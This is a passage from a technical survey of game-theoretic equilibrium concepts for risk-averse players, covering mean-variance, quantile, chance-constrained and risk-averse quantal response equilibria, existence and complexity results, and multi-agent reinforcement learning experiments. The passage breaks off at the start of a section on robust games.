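A chance constraint must hold with at least a stated probability, for example that a power company covers demand on at least 95% of days. *Chance-Constrained Games with Partially Controllable Strategies* (Charnes, Kirby and Raike, 1968) uses such constraints in a zero-sum game where random disturbances alter the players' strategies before they take effect. *Random-Payoff Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (Blau, 1974) puts the randomness in the payoffs. It gives two formulations of the players' problem, shows that their optimal values correspond one to one, and converts both into deterministic problems.

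For games with any finite number of players, Singh, Jouini and Lisser (2015), in *Existence of Nash equilibrium for Chance-Constrained Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions. Each player maximizes a quantile at their own confidence level α. If a player's payoffs are independent and normal, with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a) at action profile a, the player's score is

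Σ η(a) · μ(a) − z(α) · √( Σ η(a)² · σ(a)² ), with both sums over all action profiles a.

Here η(a) is the probability of reaching profile a, and z(α) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) ≈ 1.645.

The first sum is linear in the player's own probabilities. The square root is the length of a vector whose entries are linear in those probabilities, so its value at the average of two strategies is never more than the average of its values at the two. If z(α) is zero or positive, averaging two strategies therefore never gives a score below the average of their scores. This makes the ranking quasi-concave, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees an equilibrium whenever every α is at least 0.5. For lower α the square root raises the score, and this proof fails. Singh and colleagues also cover correlated payoffs and other bell-shaped distributions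 when every α is above 0.5. If only one action of each player has random payoffs, and these are independent and normal, an equilibrium exists at every confidence level.

If the payoffs in the running example were normal with the same means and variances, the pure equilibria would be (U,L) and (D,R) for α between 0.5 and about 0.658, only (D,R) from there to 0.669, and only (U,R) above that. Under the mean-variance score, by contrast, (U,L) is the last of the first two to stop being an equilibrium. The quantile of a normal payoff subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, which penalizes a large spread less heavily than subtracting a multiple of the variance does.

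The existence result depends on how the model treats mixing. The model scores a mixed strategy using the weighted average of the payoffs in all the cells, but a player who randomizes receives the payoff from only one cell. Suppose two actions have independent normal payoffs with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. At α = 0.95, each action alone scores 5 − 1.645 × 2 = 1.71. The formula gives an even mixture 2.67, because averaging two independent payoffs reduces the standard deviation. But a player who tosses a coin to choose an action still faces a normal payoff with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, so the true quantile is still 1.71.

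The model therefore suits a player who can divide resources between actions, such as a power company that sells part of its output in each of two markets, but is less suitable for a player who has to pick one action. The formula also averages over the opponents' mixed strategies. If the payoffs are fixed numbers, it reduces to the expected payoff for every α, so even a player with α = 0.99 does not mind being unsure of what the others will do.

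Later researchers worked on computing these equilibria. In *Nonlinear Complementarity Problems for n-Player Strategic Chance-constrained Games*, Zhang, Hadji and colleagues (2022) extend earlier two-player results to any number of players. They also report that the two-player zero-sum case reduces to a pair of convex optimization problems.

### Median games

*Description of median game theory* takes the opposite approach to mixing. The players' random choice of strategies gives each player a distribution of payoffs, which the median summarizes. The payoffs don't have to be numbers, because a median requires only that they can be ranked.

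In one game, player 1 gets 4 if both players show heads, 1 if both show tails and nothing otherwise. If player 1 shows each side half the time, the payoff is at least 1 with probability one half whatever player 2 does, so the median is at least 1. No strategy guarantees a higher median, because player 2 can always show tails, which limits the payoff to 1. To maximize the guaranteed expected payoff instead, player 1 would show heads only 20% of the time, which guarantees an average of 0.8.

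A quantile player's ranking is quasi-concave, because the probability of getting at least a given amount is linear in their own mixture, so mixing two equally good strategies never makes them worse off. But a quantile can jump when the opponent's mixture changes slightly. An action that pays 2 against R and 0 against L has a median payoff of 2 if L has probability 0.5 or less, and 0 if the probability is higher. Such jumps can violate the closed-graph condition in Nash's proof. Fiat and Papadimitriou state that some games have no equilibrium among quantile players.

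### Why a player may refuse to mix

Variance causes a different problem. If a player tosses a coin between a certain 0 and a certain 10, the payoff has a variance of 25, all of it from the coin. In general, suppose a player chooses action A with probability p and action B otherwise. Given what the others do, let the two actions have means m(A) and m(B) and variances v(A) and v(B). The variance of the mixture is

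p · v(A) + (1 − p) · v(B) + p(1 − p) · (m(A) − m(B))².

The mixture's mean is the weighted average of the two means, so its score is the weighted average of the two actions' scores, minus γp(1 − p)(m(A) − m(B))². The mixture can never score higher than the better action, and it scores the same only if A and B have the same mean and the same variance.

Mavronicolas and Monien (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, prove the equal-means condition for a wider class of scores, including the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. They use costs instead of payoffs, so their players minimize the mean cost plus a penalty.

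A player who maximizes expected payoff will mix between two actions only if their means are equal, and in a two-by-two game the opponent's mixing probability can be adjusted to make them equal. A mean-variance player also needs the variances to be equal, and one probability generally cannot satisfy both conditions. In the running example, player 1's actions have equal means when player 2 plays L with probability 2/3, but U then has a variance of 4.2 and D a variance of 11.9. The mixed equilibrium of the mean game therefore disappears for every γ above zero.

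AV@R players can also prefer either of two actions to a mixture of them. Suppose a player values an action by the average payoff over its worst half of outcomes. A certain payoff of 3 is then worth 3, and so is a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.25 and 5 otherwise. An even mixture of the two pays 1 with probability 0.125, 3 with probability 0.5 and 5 otherwise, so its worst half averages 2.5.

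A player who likes variance does not have this problem, because the extra term rewards mixing. Fiat and Papadimitriou show that players who maximize the mean plus the variance always have an equilibrium.

### A game without an equilibrium

The coin game from the median example has no equilibrium if player 2 gets 1 for a mismatch and both players have mean-variance preferences with γ = 0.1. The payoffs are fixed numbers, player 1's first:

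| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| H | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| T | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pure profile is an equilibrium, because player 2 would deviate from (H,H) and (T,T) to get a mismatch, and player 1 would deviate from (H,T) and (T,H) to get a match. If one player uses a pure strategy, the other's only best response is also pure, so both players would have to mix in any equilibrium.

Let q be the probability that player 2 shows heads. Player 1 can mix only if both actions have the same mean, which requires 4q = 1 − q, or q = 0.2. Both means are then 0.8, but H has a variance of 2.56 and T a variance of 0.16. H therefore scores 0.544 and T scores 0.784, so player 1 strictly prefers T. Player 1 never mixes, so there is no equilibrium.

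H and T have equal scores at q ≈ 0.257. Player 1's best response is T below that point and H above it. At that point both are best responses but no mixture of them is, so player 1's best probability of heads jumps from 0 to 1. Player 2 is willing to mix only if player 1 shows heads exactly half the time, which is never a best response for player 1.

The gap hardly matters in practice, though. If player 2 shows heads with probability 0.257 and player 1 tosses a fair coin, player 2 gains nothing by switching and player 1 can gain only about 0.002 on a score of 0.72, which a player might easily overlook. But Fiat and Papadimitriou point out that with other payoffs the incentive to switch can reach some 10% of the total value, which would be a real source of instability.

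The game is a variant of one in Crawford (1990), *Equilibrium without Independence*. In his version, player 1 wins a from player 2 on one match, b on the other, and nothing on a mismatch. He assumes that players prefer a higher chance of more money, and that at least one of them strictly dislikes mixing two different gambles, even equally good ones. The game then has no equilibrium unless a = b. When a = b, each player can mix evenly, which gives the other the same payoff distribution whatever they do, so neither is mixing different gambles. Player 2 in the coin game can mix for the same reason when player 1 tosses a fair coin.

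### How often equilibria are missing

Mean-variance players keep all the pure equilibria of a game with fixed payoffs, as Mavronicolas and Monien (2015) note in *Minimizing Expectation Plus Variance*. They may lose its mixed equilibria. Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that almost no game has a mixed equilibrium if every player's score is strictly convex, meaning that a mixture of two different payoff distributions always scores below the average of their scores. A large game with randomly drawn payoffs has a pure equilibrium with a probability of about 63%, so they conclude that about 37% of games have no equilibrium. The problem is rarer in small games, since only one in eight two-by-two games with independent random payoffs lacks a pure equilibrium.

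Their theorem does not quite cover their main example, the mean minus the variance. Mavronicolas and Monien construct two actions with different payoff distributions but the same mean, 2, and the same variance, 4.125. Every mixture of the two has the same score, so the score is not strictly convex in the required sense. The conclusion still holds, because Brautbar, Kearns and Syed had already proved that mixed equilibria are rare under mean-variance preferences. They also proved that such players always have a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws an action profile at random and privately tells each player what to play. But Fiat and Papadimitriou mention that players who average their best and worst possible payoffs can lack even a correlated equilibrium.

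Whether real people dislike mixing is less clear. Crawford reviews experiments on individual choices between gambles. In one, Coombs and Huang found that 45% of the observations were inconsistent with expected utility. Of those, 59% fitted a taste for mixing and 41% a distaste for it. Later experiments also found the two in roughly equal numbers. Non-existence results that assume everyone dislikes mixing may therefore apply to only some players.

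### How hard it is to tell

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium when players maximize expected payoff, so an analyst only has to find one. A game with mean-variance players may have no equilibrium, so the analyst must first determine whether one exists. Fiat and Papadimitriou argued that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

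Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to make each of several variables true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Each player has two actions for each variable, one for true and one for false, as well as one action for each condition and two spare actions. The players can mix evenly over a set of true and false values, but if those values violate a condition, they do better by switching to the action for that condition. The spare actions lead into a copy of Crawford's game, which has no equilibrium. The whole game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

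Mavronicolas and Monien found gaps and errors in the proof. Fiat and Papadimitriou agreed in a 2015 email and said they believed the gaps could be fixed. Mavronicolas and Monien then gave their own proof, which also uses Crawford's game as a trap. They show that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when the numbers in the game are small. This holds for two-player games when players penalize either the variance or the standard deviation. It also holds for games where many players each choose between two machines and each player's cost depends on who else picks the same one.

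*Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2017) proves a similar result for a broader class of scores. *NP-hardness of equilibria in case of risk-averse players* lists AV@R among the scores that meet the conditions for hardness, along with the Sharpe ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation), a case the 2015 paper had left open.

These results concern the worst case. For a two-by-two game, an analyst can check the pure profiles and then solve the two mixing equations by hand. Extreme caution or optimism can also make a problem easier. *Finding Equilibria*, by Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, studies games in which players move a token around a network, partly at random. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a game has an equilibrium with expected payoffs within given limits. If each player instead considers only the worst or only the best payoff that could occur,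 the question becomes decidable, though NP-complete. If all players consider only the best, there is a fast method.

### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford responded to the missing equilibria by redefining equilibrium. In Nash's definition, a mixed strategy describes both what a player does and what the opponent expects. Crawford objected that a player has no reason to be as uncertain about their own action as the opponent is. In his equilibrium in beliefs, the probabilities describe only what each player expects of the other. Player 2's belief about player 1 may put weight only on strategies that are best responses to player 1's belief about player 2, and vice versa.

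In the coin game, player 1 believes that player 2 will show heads with probability 0.257, and player 2 believes that player 1 will show heads with probability 0.5. Given these beliefs, both players are indifferent between heads and tails, so player 1 can pick one without randomizing. In the Nash equilibrium between players who maximize expected payoff, player 2 shows heads with probability 0.2. The higher probability of 0.257 compensates player 1 for the larger variance of heads.

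Crawford proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if the players' preferences are continuous. He replaces each player's preferences with the nearest quasi-concave ones, which amounts to filling in the gaps in the best responses. In the coin game this restores the vertical line at 0.257, which crosses player 2's graph at one half. Existing theorems guarantee that the modified game has a Nash equilibrium, and Crawford shows that this is an equilibrium in beliefs of the original game. If the players' preferences are already quasi-concave, as they are under expected utility, the best responses have no gaps and the two concepts coincide.

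The definition also answers the common complaint that businesspeople do not randomize, since players in an equilibrium in beliefs randomize only if they like to. But the theory does not predict which action player 1 will take, only that player 2 considers both equally likely. It also requires the players to know each other's beliefs, and if they met repeatedly, a player 1 who always showed heads would soon prove player 2's belief wrong. The probabilities make more sense when player 2 faces a stranger from a population in which half the people show heads. An earlier result established what players with expected utility preferences must know for their beliefs to form such an equilibrium. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends that result to a large class of other preferences.

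Another way to restore existence is to assume, as Mazumdar and colleagues do, that players are averse to everyone's randomness except their own.

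## Risk aversion towards other players' choices only

Mazumdar and colleagues first average a player's payoff over the player's own mixture, separately for each move the others might make, and apply the risk rule only to those averages. A player's own coin toss between a certain 0 and a certain 10 therefore counts as a certain 5, not as a gamble with a variance of 25.

This is enough to restore an equilibrium in the coin game, where player 1 gets 4 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails and nothing otherwise, player 2 gets 1 for a mismatch, and both have γ = 0.1. Suppose that player 1 shows heads with probability x and ignores the variance from their own coin toss. Player 1 then averages 4x against heads and 1 − x against tails. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1's score is

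4xq + (1 − x)(1 − q) − 0.1 · q(1 − q) · (5x − 1)².

The last term penalizes the variance of a gamble between 4x and 1 − x. The score is concave in x, so player 1's best x now changes smoothly with q instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Player 2's best response is also smooth, and the game has an equilibrium with x ≈ 0.52 and q ≈ 0.26.

The argument also holds for other rules. Against each move by the others, a player's average payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities, so blending two strategies blends their payoff lists in the same proportions. If the rule is concave, meaning that a blend of two lists never scores less than the average of their scores, then any blend of two best responses is also a best response, which is the third of Kakutani's four conditions.

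### Which rankings guarantee an equilibrium

*Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium existence in games with incomplete information* (Azrieli and Teper, 2011) identifies exactly which ways of ranking uncertain payoffs guarantee an equilibrium in a closely related setting. In this model, players are unsure of the state of nature, such as the level of demand in a market. Within each state, a player averages payoffs over everyone's randomizing, including the opponents'. A strategy profile therefore gives each player a list of payoffs, one for each state, and the player ranks these lists.

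Azrieli and Teper assume that the rankings are continuous and that a list with higher payoffs in every state ranks higher. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium exists in every game if and only if every player's ranking is quasi-concave. Quasi-concavity is economists' standard definition of aversion to uncertainty, a common attitude, so the condition means that every player is averse to uncertainty.

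The argument about blending proves the "if" half. For the "only if" half, suppose that player 1's ranking is not quasi-concave. Then there are two lists, f and g, that player 1 likes equally and prefers to every blend of them. Azrieli and Teper build a game in which one of player 1's actions gives roughly f and the other roughly g. Player 2 wants to match player 1's action, and small changes to f and g make player 1 want to avoid a match, so no pure profile is an equilibrium. Player 2 is willing to mix only if player 1 randomizes evenly, but an even mixture gives player 1 a roughly even blend of f and g, which is worse for player 1 than either action alone.

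Their own example has two optimists, who judge a strategy by its better state. In the first state, player 1 gets 1 at (T,L) and player 2 gets 1 at (B,L). In the second, player 1 gets 1 at (B,R) and player 2 gets 1 at (T,R). All other payoffs are zero. If player 2 plays L half the time, T gives player 1 an average of 1/2 in the first state and 0 in the second, and B gives the reverse. An even mixture gives 1/4 in both, which an optimist considers worse. Both players therefore choose pure strategies. Player 1 prefers T against L and B against R, while player 2 prefers R against T and L against B, so there is no equilibrium. Two pessimists, who judge by the worse state, would both mix evenly.

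Average value-at-risk passes the theorem's test because it is concave. The median fails. With three equally likely states, the lists (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both have a median of 1, but an even blend of them, (1, 1/2, 1/2), has a median of 1/2. Some games between players who use the median therefore have no equilibrium, even if the players ignore their own randomizing. The mean-variance score can fall when every payoff rises, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. But the score is concave, and the "if" half of the theorem doesn't need that assumption, so an equilibrium still always exists.

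Azrieli and Teper also consider rankings for which adding a fixed amount to the payoff in every state adds the same amount to the score. For these rankings, an equilibrium exists in every game only if the score is fully concave.

### Mean-variance equilibrium

Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the mean-variance score to the opponent's moves. They call the result a risk-averse equilibrium, but "mean-variance equilibrium" avoids confusion with the most-likely-best rule. They also wrongly describe the 2020 risk-averse equilibrium of Yekkehkhany and colleagues as a mean-variance concept, though its definition does not use variance.

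The calculation treats a player's actions like stocks in a portfolio. For each pair of actions j and k, the covariance

c(j, k) = Σ σ(b) · (u(j, b) − m(j)) · (u(k, b) − m(k)), summed over the opponent's moves b,

measures whether the two do well against the same moves. Here σ(b) is the probability of b, u is the payoff, and m(j) is action j's mean payoff. These numbers form the covariance matrix. If the player uses action j with probability s(j), the variance of their payoff is the sum of s(j) · s(k) · c(j, k) over all pairs, and the score is the mean minus γ times this variance.

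In the mean game of the running example, suppose player 2 plays L half the time. The payoff from U has a variance of 0.25, the payoff from D has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.5, because D's payoff is higher when U's is lower. If player 1 plays U with probability 2/3, the variance from player 2's choice is zero, because player 1's expected payoff is 11/3 against either column.

The player's problem is a quadratic program because the score contains squares and products of the probabilities and the constraints are linear. Computers solve such problems quickly. The probabilities must add up to one, and Slumbers and colleagues also require every action to have at least a small probability ε. They borrow this minimum from trembling-hand equilibrium, in which players occasionally make mistakes. The minimum makes every move of the opponent count towards the variance. Without it, a player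 who was sure of the opponent's move would see no risk.

A covariance matrix never produces a negative variance, so the score is concave and Kakutani's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game. Slumbers and colleagues also show that, as in portfolio theory, each expected payoff the player might want has a γ that gives the lowest possible variance. That γ may be hard to know in advance.

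In the running example with ε = 1%, both pure equilibria of the mean game remain equilibria, apart from the 1% mistakes, until γ reaches 1/(6ε(1 − ε)), or about 16.8. Above that value, the only equilibrium is the one in which both players use their first action with probability 2/3. Lower values of γ can also produce additional mixed equilibria. These players consider only the mean of the payoff noise, so the variation between 2 and 12 at (D,R) does not affect their choices. If they were also averse to payoff noise, (D,R) would stop being an equilibrium at a γ of about 0.095.

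### The overtaking game

Slumbers and colleagues motivate their concept with two cars that travel in opposite directions, each behind a slow tractor:

| | Second driver stays | Second driver overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver stays | 5, 5 | 0, 20 |
| First driver overtakes | 20, 0 | −50, −50 |

Suppose the other driver overtakes 1% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 0.01%, but its numbers are for 1%.) The first driver can stay in lane 99% of the time, for a mean payoff of about 5 and a variance of 0.32, or overtake 99% of the time, for a mean payoff of about 20 and a variance of 47.6. The scores are 5 − 0.32γ and 20 − 47.6γ, so Slumbers and colleagues conclude that staying in lane is optimal when γ is above 0.32.

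That conclusion compares only two strategies. If the driver overtakes with probability x, the score is

4.95 + 14.35x − γ · 0.0099 · (5 + 65x)².

At γ = 0.32 the best x is about 0.46, which scores 7.7, compared with about 5 for staying in lane and 4 for overtaking. Staying in lane as often as the rules allow is optimal only when γ is above about 1.97.

Mean-variance preferences still make the drivers more careful in equilibrium. In the symmetric mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver overtakes with probability 3/13, or 23%, and both overtake in about 5% of encounters. In the symmetric mean-variance equilibrium with γ = 0.5, each driver overtakes about 3% of the time, and both overtake in less than 0.1% of encounters.

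### Stags and cars

Slumbers and colleagues tested the concept in larger games, where AI agents learned by trial and error. Their training method builds up a small population of learned strategies and treats these as the actions of a matrix game. They compared populations that mixed strategies according to the mean-variance equilibrium with populations that mixed them uniformly or according to Nash, trembling-hand or quantal response equilibrium. They also compared them with plain self-play.

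One game was a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid with two players, a stag and two plants. A plant was worth 2 points. If both players reached the stag together, each got 5, but a player who met it alone lost 2. With γ = 0.15, the mean-variance population on average caught 0.5 stags and gathered 19.9 plants, while the other populations caught 26 to 29 stags and gathered about one plant.

Slumbers and colleagues present gathering plants as the safe choice, because hunting fails if the partner does something else. When they paired their mean-variance agents with agents trained on Nash equilibrium, the Nash agents kept hunting alone and the stag often caught them. But when the mean-variance agents played each other, the stag caught them 5.7 times on average, more often than in four of the five other populations. By the game's own scoring, they earned less than a quarter as much as the Nash population,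 so their caution protected them from an unreliable partner but greatly reduced their earnings with a reliable one.

The results were better in a driving simulation based on the overtaking game. Two learning cars drove towards each other on a road with six slower cars. A crash cost 2 points and reaching the destination earned 2, with smaller rewards for good speed and penalties for coming too close. The table gives averages over five training runs, each tested on 50 episodes with γ = 0.5.

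| | Mean-variance | Range of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 5.5 | 38.5 to 43 |
| Arrivals | 46 | 7 to 11.5 |
| Average reward | 4.36 | −0.69 to 1.60 |
| Variance of reward | 0.33 | 1.44 to 1.70 |

The mean-variance cars waited for oncoming traffic to pass before overtaking, while the Nash cars overtook at once and usually crashed. The mean-variance cars also had the highest average reward, so drivers who care only about average reward should have preferred to wait too. Part of the difference is therefore probably due to the other methods failing to learn good strategies, rather than to Nash equilibrium itself.

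### Penalizing only the losses

The variance penalty counts unexpectedly high payoffs as a risk, which Slumbers and colleagues list as a limitation. *Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making* (Slumbers, Evans and colleagues, 2025) replaces the variance with a penalty for payoffs below a threshold. Each shortfall is raised to a power that the analyst chooses, and the penalty is the average of the results. With a threshold of 0 and a power of 2, staying in lane in the overtaking game carries no penalty, because it pays 5 or 0. Overtaking falls short by 50 in 1% of cases, so its average squared shortfall is 25. The 2025 concept also covers random payoffs, which the 2023 version ignores.

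The matrix that replaces the covariance matrix is not symmetric and may not give a concave score. The researchers make it symmetric and, if necessary, replace it with the nearest matrix that gives a concave score. Their existence proof covers the game with the adjusted matrix, so players may be optimizing a slightly different penalty from the original. The researchers report that the adjustment makes little difference in practice.

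### Quantal responses

In a Nash equilibrium, a player never chooses an action that is even slightly worse than another. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium in 1995 for players who make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the most common version, the logit response, the probability of each action is proportional to

exp(expected payoff / ε),

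where ε now measures how error-prone the player is. Suppose that in the mean game of the running example player 2 plays L half the time, so that U is worth 3.5 and D is worth 4. Player 1 then chooses D 62% of the time if ε = 1 and 99% of the time if ε = 0.1. As ε goes to zero, the response becomes an ordinary best response.

The logit response also describes a player who never makes mistakes but is penalized for being predictable. If π(a) is the probability of action a, this player maximizes the expected payoff minus ε · Σ π(a) · ln π(a). Other penalties produce other quantal responses. The log-barrier penalty, −ε · Σ ln π(a), grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

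### Adding risk aversion

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, combine quantal responses with convex risk measures. A risk measure is convex if it meets three conditions:

1. A gamble that never pays less than another is never riskier.
2. Adding a certain amount to a gamble lowers its risk by that amount.
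3. A blend of two gambles is never riskier than the average of the two risks.

Every convex risk measure has an equivalent description in terms of an imaginary adversary, who replaces the opponent's actual mixture with a worse one but pays a penalty for changing it. A player with mixture π, facing an opponent with mixture σ, maximizes

min over p of [average payoff of π against p + D(p, σ)/τ] − ε · ν(π).

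D measures how far the adversary's mixture p is from σ, and ν is the quantal response penalty. A larger τ lowers the adversary's penalty for distorting the mixture, so the player is more risk-averse. For AV@R over the worst half of outcomes, the adversary can raise the probability of any outcome to at most twice its value under σ, without penalty.

Suppose D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, and τ is 1. Suppose also that player 2 in the running example plays L half the time. Action D pays player 1 an average of 3 against L and 5 against R. The adversary raises the probability of L from 50% to 88%, which lowers the average payoff from 4 to 3.24. The penalty adds back 0.33, so player 1 values the action at 3.57.

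A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium is a profile in which every player maximizes this objective. The objective is concave in the player's own mixture, so an equilibrium always exists, even if ε is zero and players make no mistakes.

### Why the equilibrium is easier to compute

No fast general method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium, even in two-player games. The problem is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of other problems whose solutions certainly exist but are hard to find. Quantal responses alone help only if ε is large enough for the particular game's payoffs and number of actions. Risk aversion alone is not enough either, and it can make otherwise easy games harder. Mazumdar and colleagues give a zero-sum game in which some changes benefit both players once they are averse to risk.

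With both features, a condition on the players alone is enough. For common choices of D and ν in a two-player game, Mazumdar and colleagues require

ε₁ · ε₂ · τ₁ · τ₂ ≥ 1.

The players can then find an equilibrium with any no-regret learning method, which adjusts a player's strategy each round so that, in the long run, no single fixed strategy would have done noticeably better.

The payoffs do not appear in the condition because their effects cancel in the four-player game that includes the two adversaries as players. Player 1's payoff table matters only to player 1 and the first adversary, and what one gains from it the other loses, so it drops out when the players' incentives are added up. Player 2 affects player 1 only through the penalty D(p, σ)/τ, which contains no payoffs. The condition ensures that the quantal response penalties, whose strength is ε, outweigh this remaining effect,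 whose strength is 1/τ.

*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) weakens the condition to 16 · ε₁ · ε₂ · τ₁ · τ₂ > 1 and proves that the equilibrium is then unique. If both players have ε = 0.2, each needs a τ of at least 5 under the first condition but only more than 1.25 under the second. The unit of payoff doesn't matter, because doubling a player's payoffs has the same effect as halving their ε and doubling their τ, which leaves the product unchanged.

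Players approach Nash behavior as ε and τ both go to zero. The condition excludes that case, because a player who rarely makes mistakes has to be very cautious to satisfy it. The result therefore does not make Nash equilibrium easy to compute.

Uniqueness also has a drawback in games where players would like to coordinate. The mean game of the running example has three Nash equilibria. With the log-barrier penalty, Kullback-Leibler divergence, and ε = 0.5 and τ = 2 for both players, it has a single equilibrium, in which each player uses their first action about 54% of the time. Their average payoff is 3.72, below the 4 at (U,L) and the 5 at (D,R). An engineer who needs a predictable outcome might accept the lower payoff, but two firms that could agree on (D,R) would not.

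### Games with many rounds and many players

Mazumdar and colleagues extend the concept to Markov games, in which the players' actions affect both their payoffs and the situation they face next. If the number of rounds is fixed, the analyst can solve the game backwards from the last round. Players can also be averse to the randomness in how the situation changes. In a test on a grid with a cliff, two agents had to reach their goals, and their moves became less reliable when they were close together. A very cautious agent stayed far from the cliff and never reached its goal. When that agent was less cautious, it reached its goal, and the other agent waited until the path was clear.

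Games without a fixed end are harder because there is no last round to start from. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) handles them by computing a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium in every situation and repeatedly updating estimates of each action's long-run value. Zhang and Mazumdar avoid computing a full equilibrium at each step. Their agents adjust their strategies in large steps and their value estimates in small ones, which is the reverse of the usual practice. The process provably converges if future payoffs count for little enough.

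In one experiment, on a chasing game, the risk-averse agents earned an average of 36.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Two standard methods earned 35.5 and 30.2, with standard deviations of 4.9 and 9.5. Some of the experiments used parameters that do not satisfy the theorem's condition, so mild risk aversion may stabilize learning more widely than the theorem guarantees.

Two other extensions date from 2026. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* replaces a large population with an average agent and shows that the resulting equilibrium is approximately an equilibrium of the game with finitely many agents. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* covers players who draw numbers from bell-shaped distributions. The equilibria correspond to the Nash equilibria of a simpler game in which each player chooses only the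 center of their distribution.

*Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (Huang, Pham and Haskell, 2020) presents an earlier model with a similar aim, and also uses Kakutani's theorem in its existence proof. However, its risk formula includes the player's own randomizing. With AV@R, one of its examples, a player may then prefer either of two actions to a mixture of them, so the proof is sure to hold only if players average over their own mixtures before applying the risk measure.

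### When these equilibria are Nash equilibria

If Azrieli and Teper's players all rank payoff lists by expected value under a common prior, their equilibrium is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. A mean-variance equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if γ and the minimum probability are both zero. If the minimum probability is zero, the pure equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria for every γ, because a player who is sure of the opponent's move faces no variance.

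Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium becomes ordinary quantal response equilibrium as τ goes to zero, and Nash equilibrium if ε goes to zero as well. As τ grows without limit, players guard against the worst the opponent could do, whatever the opponent actually does.

If ε is zero but τ is not, the choice of the divergence D matters. Under Kullback-Leibler divergence, the adversary cannot give weight to a move that the opponent never makes, so every pure Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium. The reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which swaps the two distributions, lets the adversary give weight to such moves. At (D,R) in the mean game, player 1 would then worry about L if τ were above 0.5, even though player 2 never plays L.

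### Ignoring one's own dice

A very risk-averse player 1 in the coin game would show heads 20% of the time, which gives an average payoff of 0.8 whatever player 2 does. Player 1 would count this as a certain 0.8. But if player 2 shows heads, player 1 gets 4 one time in five and nothing otherwise. Shareholders who dislike volatile profits would dislike them just as much if the firm's own randomizing had caused the volatility.

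In the overtaking game, the driver with γ = 0.32 overtakes 46% of the time because the calculation, which leaves out the driver's own randomizing, gives this mixture a variance of only 12. Including that randomizing raises the variance to about 73, above the 48.5 from always overtaking. The driver must also be able to commit to the random result, because a driver who draws "overtake" would rather stay in lane, which scores 4.9 against 3.8 for overtaking.

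Mazumdar and colleagues defend the assumption because it is common in control theory, where only the environment is uncertain, and because an equilibrium may not exist without it. The second reason is a good one for an analyst to make the assumption, but it does not explain why a player would think this way. As in chance-constrained games, the assumption is easier to accept when a "mixture" is really a division of resources.

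Mazumdar and colleagues also offer a version without this kind of hedging. The player computes the risk of each action separately, then averages these risks over their own mixture. The player is therefore willing to mix only between actions with equal risk, and has no reason to switch after the randomization picks one. Because the objective is linear in the player's own probabilities, an equilibrium exists even if the risk rule is not concave, as long as each action's risk changes continuously with the opponents' mixtures.

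In this version of the coin game, player 1 shows heads half the time and player 2 shows heads with probability 0.257, as in Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs. In the mean game of the running example, with Kullback-Leibler divergence, τ = 1 and no mistakes, each player uses their first action with probability 0.58 in the mixed equilibrium. Under the version that averages payoffs first, that probability stays at 2/3, as in the Nash equilibrium, because this mix gives the player the same average payoff against either move.

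## Worst cases and unknown probabilities

Every ranking so far starts from probabilities that the players know, but a firm launching a new kind of product may not know them. Economists call a gamble risky if its probabilities are known and ambiguous if they are not. In a 1961 thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because someone who thinks red has less than an even chance there must think black has more, and should prefer the second urn when betting on black.

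Bayes-Nash equilibrium needs probabilities because players use them to calculate expected payoffs and to judge how likely each type of opponent is. Players may assign different probabilities, and *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) offers a general way to prove that an equilibrium exists when they do. But each player still needs one definite probability distribution.

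### Robust games

In 2006 Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed robust games, in which players have no probabilities for their payoffs and know only the uncertainty set, which contains every payoff table that might be the true one. A strategy's worst-case payoff is its lowest expected payoff under any table in the set, with the expectation taken only over the players' own randomizing. In a robust-optimization equilibrium, each player's strategy has the highest worst-case payoff available, given the other players' strategies.

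Suppose that the players of the running example know the possible payoffs in each cell but not their probabilities, and that any combination of draws could occur. The lowest payoffs are:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| D | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

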